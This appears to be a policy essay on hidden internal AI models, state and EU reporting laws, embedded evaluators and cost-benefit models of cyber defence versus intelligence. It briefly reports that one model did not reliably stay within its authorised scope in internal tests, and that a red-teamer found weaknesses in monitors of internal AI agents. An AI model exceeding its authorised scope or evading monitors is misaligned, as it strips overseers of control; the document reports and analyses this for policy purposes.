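*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will keep more of their best models to themselves. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, a company's scarcest employees, may be worth more in that job than as a product. Selling it would also give competitors access. A state seeking a military advantage has even less reason to release a model, because it does not need customers and a release would show its enemies what to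 defend against.

### Four models from 2026

In 2026, outsiders learned about four American AI models that most of them could not use. The developers disclosed most of this information themselves, with two exceptions. One was a leaked draft announcement, dated to 26 March by *Claude Mythos*, an article from AI/ML API, a company that sells access to AI models. The other was a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

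| Model | What outsiders learned | From whom | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 26 March: the model exists. 7 April: it is unusually good at finding software flaws | A leak, then Anthropic | Use it, apart from about 50 organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August: it may have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber skills. 1 September: it has | OpenAI | Use it before the rollout began on 3 September, or use its full cyber skills after that |
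| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September: OpenAI has shelved a release planned for October | The Wall Street Journal | Test it |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September: OpenAI claims a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. 6 October: the model has written 722 manuscripts | OpenAI | Use it, or test its other skills |

Mythos Preview was already in use when the public heard of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its staff had used the model widely during the later stages of its development. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google among the first partners, so even a competitor could use a model that most governments could not examine.

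Researchers define internal models differently. Stix and colleagues include only models that nobody outside the laboratory can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work inside the laboratory, such as writing training code, even if customers can use it too. The second definition is more useful to a government that wants to know how fast a laboratory is improving its AI.

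The British government knew more about Astra than the public did. Its AI Security Institute tested a version before release and reported its findings on 28 September, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). It could do so because OpenAI cooperated. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public had a newspaper report that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

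The mathematics model is unusual because outsiders can check its work without using it. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, though OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors. The verified proofs are good evidence that the model is strong at mathematics, but they provide very little evidence about whether it could also break codes.

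### What a hidden model could do

The most valuable use may be AI research. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. That is the company's own figure, and research as a whole would speed up by less. Suppose half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments to run. If the model makes the other half four times as fast, the project takes 62.5 percent of the original time, and the laboratory works 1.6 times as fast. A rival could therefore do about 19 months' work in a year, a gain of seven months, without buying more chips or releasing anything.

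Staff may also have access to a more dangerous version of a model than the public gets. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can change experimental code or launch training runs. A foreign tester who examines only the released version could therefore underestimate how dangerous the internal version is.

A hidden model could also be used to collect software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws when Anthropic announced it, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic gave the software industry time to prepare, but a ministry with the same model could have kept the list secret, and its victims might have learned of the model only when the attacks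 began.

Military planning is the least documented of these uses. A ministry could give a private model secret intelligence on an enemy's ports, fuel stocks and railways, and ask it to look for weak points in thousands of versions of a plan. It would be reluctant to send that material to a company's public service. But a plan still needs accurate intelligence and troops who can carry it out, so a better planner alone is probably less dangerous than a large collection of unknown software flaws.

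### How long can a lead stay hidden?

Hidden leads may not last long. AI companies need revenue to pay for chips, documents leak, and employees talk or move to competitors. If those pressures are strong enough, a government can wait for a model to be released and lose only a few months.

The record of American companies mostly supports this. Stix and colleagues found limited public evidence, but it includes GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before release. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and did not make it available until early 2024.

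Commercial pressure still looked strong in 2026. OpenAI began rolling out Astra 27 days after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating. Competitors were also catching up. About four months after Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched it in Anthropic's hacking tests.

Leaks are less reassuring. The leak that revealed Mythos Preview was a draft blog post, which Anthropic had written because it was about to announce the model, and the public learned of the model only 12 days sooner than it otherwise would have. A ministry keeping a model secret would not write such a post. The report on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that unreleased models leak, since OpenAI had decided against releasing that model, but OpenAI had been preparing for an October launch and had probably told many people about it. None of the four models is known to have become public because a researcher changed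 employers.

These examples are also biased, because outsiders can measure a hidden lead only after learning of the model, so a model still secret after three years would not appear in the list. Some companies may be able to resist commercial pressure too. Stix and colleagues point to Safe Superintelligence, which says it plans to build only one product, a safe superintelligence. Its investors have apparently agreed to wait, as a treasury funding a defence ministry might.

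Even six months is a long time for a defender. In the invented case at the start, the rival went from its discovery to its first attack in 90 days.

### Reporting duties at home

A government can require its own companies to report on internal models. These reports give defenders an earlier view of what a rival may soon be able to do, although they do not reveal what the rival already has. Suppose American companies use a model for three months before release, and Chinese models match it six months after release. A power company that hears of the new capability on release has six months to prepare, but it would have nine if its government warned it when internal use began.

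California and New York have written duties of this kind into law, and the European Union has a partial equivalent. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of the Californian law, and the New York State Senate has published the RAISE Act. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

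| Law | Reports on internal use | Deadline for serious incidents | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
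| EU | A description of internal use in the model report, which is due when the model goes on the market | Depends on the type of incident | The EU's AI Office |

Both states keep the summaries of internal use confidential, but New York lets its office share them with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but does not list the summaries among the documents they may send. A national cyber agency that wants early notice may therefore find New York's law more useful.

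The summaries may not help such an agency much. A company has to summarise its own assessment of the risk, but neither state requires it to list its internal models or give their test scores. A model that staff start using the day after one summary may not appear in another for three months. The duty also applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a laboratory that sells nothing could be exempt. Both states also use the 10²⁶ compute threshold, and a company with a more efficient training method could stay below it.

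California requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. Letting outside organisations use it counts, so a programme like Project Glasswing probably qualifies, but use by employees alone does not. Models being tested before release have already affected other organisations' systems, but such incidents may not count as critical under either state's definition. Except in some cases where a model deceives its developer, the definitions require death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage).

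Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out both sides. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which can include using it themselves, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. But it exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service. A company that uses a model to help design the next one could claim that it is only doing research. Kwon and Casper consider the scientific exemption narrow, though they agree the boundaries are unclear.

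The EU's code of practice mentions the use of models to develop other models, but it is mainly useful once a developer decides to release a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must complete the code's risk process before major deployment decisions, such as a release on the European market. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European ministry's own model for those purposes. The American state laws also exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk.

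Charnock and colleagues propose that these reports include more useful information. Developers would say how far their internal models had moved ahead of their public ones in fields such as hacking, how long the internal models worked without human direction, and what share of the computing power used to run the company's models went to internal ones. They would report test scores after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The public would see summaries, and regulators would see the sensitive details. A government preparing its defences would benefit most from learning of a sudden jump in hacking skill, and that news should not have to wait for the next quarterly report.

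### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can check claims that readers of a written report must take on trust. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where American regulators have inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it arrives. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedded evaluators at AI companies. Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

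An earlier trial suggests that evaluators would find things a company had missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and Charnock and colleagues report that he discovered several new weaknesses. One trial cannot establish how often evaluators would succeed, and finding a project that a company wanted to hide would be harder than testing safeguards they knew existed, as Rein did.

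Evaluators would need to see the company's records of computing use as well as the models it chose to show them. If a fifth of the chips were running a job that nobody had described, the evaluators could ask what it was. They would also need permission to tell the government about a dangerous capability without first asking the company. Otherwise, the people who could repair a water network might never learn of the discovery. A voluntary arrangement gives evaluators neither right unless the company agrees. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act.

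### Judging a foreign laboratory

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has the right to inspect the other country's internal models, so each has to infer what it can from partial signs. Besides using its intelligence agencies, each government can watch the products its rival releases. If a company with little new compute suddenly starts to release better models twice as often, an internal model may be doing some of the research. If customers find it increasingly hard to get access, the company may have moved chips to internal work, or the product may be popular. Neither sign would justify more than a closer look.

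Governments, such as those of the United States and China, could also agree to tell each other privately when an internal model passed a certain level of hacking ability. Neither side could verify the reports at first, but a later release would sometimes expose a lie. If a Chinese company released a model in June and said its staff had been using it since January, American officials could check whether the Chinese government had reported it in January. They could not do this for a model that stayed secret. Charnock and colleagues also warn that news of a large shift towards internal use could lead competitors to speed up their own AI research, and rival armed forces would probably react at least as strongly.

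A government that gets no such reports can still allow for hidden models when it sets its triggers. In the earlier example, where the limit for foreign models doubled every four months, repairs had to start when those models could complete 10-hour hacking tasks. If the rival's best internal model is h months ahead of its public one, the formula becomes

**threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^((L + h) ÷ doubling time)**

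If the hidden lead is six months, as it was with GPT-4, the threshold falls from 10 hours to about three and a half. Repairs would start much earlier, but there would be more false alarms. No choice of h covers a ministry whose secret model has jumped far beyond anything its country has released, and in that case the defender has only the protections already running.

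## What standing defences and intelligence cost, and what each buys

A government could spend the same money on standing defences or on spies and analysts. To choose between them, it needs to know what each costs and how much harm each would prevent. Some of the costs are public.

### What governments spend now

The American government publishes its total intelligence budget but very little about what the money buys. For fiscal year 2024, the Director of National Intelligence reported $76.5 billion for national programmes, and the Pentagon reported $29.8 billion for military ones. The share spent on foreign AI is secret. The total covers everything from satellites to counter-terrorism, so it is a poor guide to what one more source inside a Chinese laboratory would cost.

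Testing foreign models costs far less. CAISI, which does this work in the United States, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A letter from House members (2026) gives the same figure, as part of $55 million for AI research at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million and reports that the administration wants $28 million for fiscal 2027, partly to analyse advanced Chinese models. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the job needs closer to $100 million. Even with a larger budget, CAISI could not expand its team immediately, because the people it needs can earn much more at an AI company.

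Britain spends more on testing than the United States. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff, which suggests a budget of somewhat under $60 million a year. In the October 2026 Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). He also announced £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in the country's networks, £60 million for the first phase of a "Cyber Shield" run by AI agents, and £40 million for a unit to investigate agents that go rogue. Budget announcements often cover several years, so these sums are not directly comparable with CAISI's yearly figure.

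American spending on civilian cyber defence is larger, but its future is uncertain. The Biden administration's fiscal 2025 budget requested about $13 billion for cybersecurity at civilian agencies. CISA, the agency that helps protect infrastructure, had been receiving roughly $3 billion a year. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the Trump administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut CISA's funding by about $707 million. MeriTalk found a smaller cut of about $360 million in the budget's appendix and could not explain the difference. Congress may not agree to either. A year earlier, the administration proposed cutting $491 million, but lawmakers from both parties preferred a cut of $134 million.

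Biodefence spending is harder to add up, because several departments share it and much of it overlaps with ordinary public health. Congress gave the Strategic National Stockpile, which holds medicines and protective equipment, about $980 million in fiscal 2024, for example. Britain's new National AI Biosecurity Initiative will get £165 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The government will spend £100 million on a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* reports that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory £200 million in credits for their models, though the credits probably cost the companies less than that to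 provide.

Public budgets also leave out much of the cost of standing defences, because private companies bear it. When a power company keeps its manual switches and trains staff to use them, the expense appears in its own accounts, mixed with ordinary wages and maintenance. A government that ordered every company to do the same would spend almost nothing itself, but customers would pay through their bills.

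### The price of an AI warning system

The most detailed public cost estimate for new intelligence work comes from Balakrishnan and colleagues, who propose a three-phase plan for forecasting wars and coups with AI. They had hoped to do a standard cost-benefit analysis, but found too many unknowns because nobody had built the technology. Instead, they judged which new military space organisation each phase would resemble and used figures from a 2019 Congressional Budget Office study of those organisations.

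| Phase | Staff | Start-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: common standards and better data | 40–300 | Under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| 2: a set of specialised models | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
| 3: one large simulation | 400–600 | $520 million–$1.06 billion | $80–120 million |

If the third phase needed as many people as a small military department, it could cost up to $3.24 billion to start and $1.54 billion a year to run. These figures may be far too low, because the estimates they are borrowed from cover only staff and facilities. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite industry estimates that training a leading model might cost $10 billion by 2026, and they doubt that even a $100 billion computing cluster would be enough for the third phase. They expect private companies to do much of the development, so governments would not have to pay for all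 of it.

The first phase is a much safer purchase than the third because it is cheap, and better data would help analysts with many other questions even if nobody built the simulation. But little of the plan applies to software-driven jumps, so a government worried mainly about those would get less for its money than these totals suggest.

### A simple model of the benefits

An invented model makes the comparison easier. Suppose that

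**expected yearly loss = p × H × (1 − r) × (1 − q × a × s)**

Here p is the chance of a harmful surprise in a given year, and H is the loss it would cause a country with no defences and no warning. Standing defences remove a share r of that loss. As before, q is the chance that a correct warning arrives in time and a is the chance that leaders respond well to it. If they do, their response avoids a share s of the remaining loss.

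Suppose p is 5 percent and H is $500 billion, so an unprotected country would lose an average of $25 billion a year. If the country has no standing defences (r = 0), and q is 40 percent, a is 50 percent and s is 60 percent, warnings prevent 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12 percent of that loss, leaving $22 billion a year. The table shows what happens if the government improves one thing at a time.

| Improvement | Expected yearly loss | Saving |
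|---|---|---|
| None | $22.0 billion | |
| Timely warnings rise from 40% to 60% | $20.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Leaders respond well to 90% of warnings instead of 50% | $19.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Standing defences remove 20% of the loss | $17.6 billion | $4.4 billion |

Extra intelligence saves the least because a warning prevents no loss unless leaders act on it. They act on only half of the additional warnings, and their response then avoids only 60 percent of the loss. Standing defences work without a warning. If the two cost the same, defences are the better purchase once they remove more than about 7 percent of the $22 billion loss, which is roughly the $1.5 billion that extra intelligence saves. Even if the intelligence spending made a timely warning certain, it would save $4.5 billion, barely more than defences that remove a fifth of the loss.

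If the options cost the same, a government can make this comparison without knowing how likely (p) or how damaging (H) a surprise would be. Doubling either one doubles all the savings and leaves their order unchanged.

### When intelligence is the better purchase

The order changes if leaders make good use of warnings. Suppose they act on 90 percent of them and the response avoids 90 percent of the loss. The extra intelligence then saves about $4.1 billion, while defences that remove 20 percent save $3.4 billion. In that case, defences would have to remove about 24 percent to be the better choice.

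Intelligence also saves more than the defences if the defences are weak. A rival whose new model finds flaws that nobody else knows about might get past most of a country's defences. If they removed only 5 percent of the loss, they would save $1.1 billion, less than the intelligence would. A sceptic should therefore question the 20 percent figure first, and nobody has measured it for an attack by an AI system better than the defender's own. Separate estimates for offline backups, network barriers and automatic patching would be more useful than one for "defence", because each measure could fail against very different attacks.

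Differences in price matter just as much. Suppose the extra intelligence costs $200 million a year and the defences cost $3 billion. At the starting figures, the intelligence saves $7.50 for every dollar spent and the defences save about $1.50, so the government should buy the intelligence first. It should then buy the defences too, because they would still save $4.1 billion, which is more than they cost.

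If p, the yearly chance of a surprise, is 2.5 percent instead of 5, every saving is halved. The intelligence is still well worth its cost, but the defences now cost more than they save. Two officials who agree about how well everything works could therefore disagree about whether the defences are worth their cost, just because one expects a surprise every 20 years and the other every 40.

The same arithmetic, applied to some real budgets with the starting figures, gives rough break-even points. The second phase of the warning plan would have to raise the chance of a timely warning by three to six percentage points to cover its running costs. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to the $100 million Obernolte has in mind would pay for itself if leaders acted on another 1.5 percent of warnings because of the results. The proposed $707 million cut to CISA would save money overall only if the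 lost programmes would have prevented less than about 3 percent of the damage.

These thresholds are low mostly because the example assumes a one in 20 chance each year of losing $500 billion. If the chance were one in 200, each threshold would be ten times as high. The warning plan would then have to raise q by at least 32 points, which seems implausible, and CAISI would have to raise a by 15 points, which may be plausible. Low-cost measures are the easiest to justify when people disagree about the chance of such a loss.

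### A warning with nothing to activate

Defences and intelligence are partly substitutes. Once defences have removed 20 percent of the loss, a warning can prevent less, so the same improvement in intelligence is worth $1.2 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

But a warning is useful only if the government has something ready to activate. If a minister learns that a rival is about to attack hospitals, and the hospitals have no offline records and no staff who can work without computers, s is close to zero and the warning is worth almost nothing. Improvements to different parts of the response reinforce one another. Raising both q to 60 percent and a to 90 percent saves $5.1 billion, while the savings from making each improvement alone add up to $3.9 billion.

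Many standing defences increase the value of a warning as well as limiting the damage without one. A company that has divided its network into sections can close one section when it hears of a threat, while a company with a single open network has to shut down everything or nothing. Suppose spending of this kind removes 10 percent of the loss by itself and raises s from 60 to 80 percent. The extra intelligence would then save $1.8 billion, more than it did before the country had any defences. In general, the value of an additional warning rises and falls with

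**(1 − r) × a × s**

so a defence makes intelligence more valuable if it raises s by a larger proportion than it lowers 1 − r. Closing unused network connections permanently would mostly raise r, and training people to disconnect the others in an emergency would mostly raise s.

Intelligence can also improve defences by showing which ones to build first, but the two sometimes conflict. A flaw in widely used software is a way into both the rival's computers and the government's own, so repairing it everywhere may shut out the government's spies. Suppose a set of repairs removes 2 percent of the expected loss but lowers the chance of a timely warning from 40 to 35 percent. The net saving is only about $70 million. The case for repair is stronger than that figure suggests, since the rival may already know about the flaw and criminals can use it too, but the government's spies would still lose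 useful access.

The cheapest improvement may be in how governments make decisions. In *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments cannot eliminate surprise but can stop it from turning into a strategic defeat. They blame surprise mostly on agencies that are too slow to combine what they know and decide what to do. Their remedies include exercises with several simultaneous crises, ministers delegating authority in advance, and a yearly assessment of how fast departments decide and recover. They would count fewer overly hasty escalations as progress, as well as fewer delays.

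The report's contributors have long experience in Australian intelligence, so they have no obvious reason to undervalue their former colleagues' work. They do want some more analysis, from a small team that looks for dangers spanning several departments. But an exercise costs far less than a new agency with 1,200 staff. In the invented model, raising *a* from 50 to 90 percent saves more than the improvement in intelligence does, and a few exercises could achieve far less than that and still be worth the money.

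### Costs and benefits outside the formula

Alert fatigue weakens the case for buying more warnings. The formula assumes that leaders respond to the same share of warnings, a, however many they receive. If extra false alarms cut a from 50 to 33 percent, raising q from 40 to 60 percent has no benefit. Earlier notice can also do harm. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that policymakers who hear of a problem sooner may decide it does not need their attention yet, and a minister who sets a report aside in March may have forgotten it by September.

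Standing defences carry a different risk, because the threat may never come. If the chance of a harmful surprise is 5 percent a year, a country has about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. A government that had spent $3 billion a year would then have paid $30 billion for protection it never needed against a rival. The decision could still have been right, just as it can be right to insure a house that never burns down, but the officials responsible would find it hard to defend to a budget committee. They would also face pressure to cut the programme in its ninth year, when the danger might be greater than it was in the first.

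A rival may also mistake defence for preparation to attack. If the rival's alarm raised the chance of a harmful surprise from 5 to 6.25 percent, it would cancel the benefit of defences that cut the loss from such a surprise by 20 percent. Ordinary software repairs are unlikely to have this effect.

The largest factor left out probably favours defences, because they also protect against criminals and accidents, which involve many of the same weaknesses that a rival would exploit. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' report on the British plans. Working backups and fast repairs helped the organisations that had them, whether or not a hostile state had made a breakthrough.

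Costly computer failures can happen without an attacker. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and staff had to repair them by hand. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites estimates that the failure cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion. The faulty product was a security program, so the accident also shows that defences can fail.

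Suppose ordinary crime and accidents cost a country $50 billion a year, and the defences in the example prevent 5 percent of that. The $2.5 billion saved each year covers most of their $3 billion cost, without counting any protection against a rival. Even with the chance of a surprise at 2.5 percent, the total saving would now be $4.7 billion, enough to justify the defences. A government that wants its policy to survive disagreement about foreign AI should therefore start with protections that pay for themselves in ordinary years. Intelligence has side benefits too, since a source recruited to report on AI may also learn about missiles, but the public cannot see most of these benefits.

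### Could better protection win the AI race?

Jackson, who works at RAND, argues that managing the risks of AI well is itself a competitive advantage. He expects accidents to become a normal part of life as companies connect fast and unpredictable AI agents to complicated systems such as power grids. He compares reaching the most advanced AI first to winning a sprint, after which a marathon begins. Success in the marathon depends on the gains from AI minus the damage it does, added up over many years. Jackson finds that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's main AI policies treat managing that damage as a national advantage.

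His main illustration is a runner-up that gets advanced AI later than the winner but suffers 5 percent less damage from it. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits and does the winner $90 billion a year in damage. The winner gains $10 billion a year, while the runner-up suffers $85.5 billion in damage and gains $14.5 billion. If the runner-up starts three years late, its total gain passes the winner's in the tenth year. If the winner's damage were $102 billion a year instead, the winner would lose $2 billion a year while the runner-up gained about $3 billion.

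Jackson's argument is useful to anyone defending a resilience budget because it does not depend on a hostile breakthrough. Most of the measures he recommends work before anybody knows who caused an incident. They include limits on how fast an AI agent can act, separate controls for each customer's systems in a data centre, and ways to run infrastructure without AI. He acknowledges that non-AI fallbacks cost money to maintain and are less efficient to use, and that a company may hesitate to pay for protection if a careless supplier could still expose it to harm. He suggests that companies could solve this second problem by acting together, or that governments could take the lead.

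The strongest objection to Jackson is that speed may matter more than he allows. The runner-up in the example catches up so quickly because damage consumes nearly all of the benefits. If the damage were only $10 billion, a 5 percent reduction would be worth $0.5 billion a year, and the runner-up would need more than 500 years to overtake the leader. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when accidents are small. His cases also don't cover two of the outcomes that a government preparing for a software-driven jump fears most. He explicitly contrasts his cases with those in which the first country gains a massive and lasting advantage, and he leaves out the possibility that others attack the winner to deny it the technology.

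Growth would make a late start an even greater disadvantage. Suppose both the benefits and the damage grow every year, because better AI helps to build better AI, and the runner-up always stays three years behind. If both grow by more than about 13 percent a year, the runner-up's yearly gain never reaches the winner's, even with its 5 percent advantage. A country that delayed its AI work by three years to be safer would then lose more than it gained.

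Protection can also reduce the benefits of AI. Jackson notes that some of AI's most valuable uses depend on fast, closely connected systems, while slack and human checks make accidents easier to contain. If precautions reduced the runner-up's benefits by 5 percent, it would give up $5 billion to avoid $4.5 billion of damage. It would gain $9.5 billion a year while the winner gained $10 billion, so it would never catch up.

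These objections are strong against precautions that slow AI down, but much weaker against those that don't. Keeping an offline copy of a hospital's records does not slow the AI that reads its scans, and a country can pay for such copies and still try to win the sprint. Jackson similarly says that many of his measures concern how people use AI rather than how companies build it. Measures such as a human check on every command that an AI agent sends to the power grid are harder to judge. Before ordering one, a government would need to know how much it would slow the AI as well as how much damage it would prevent.
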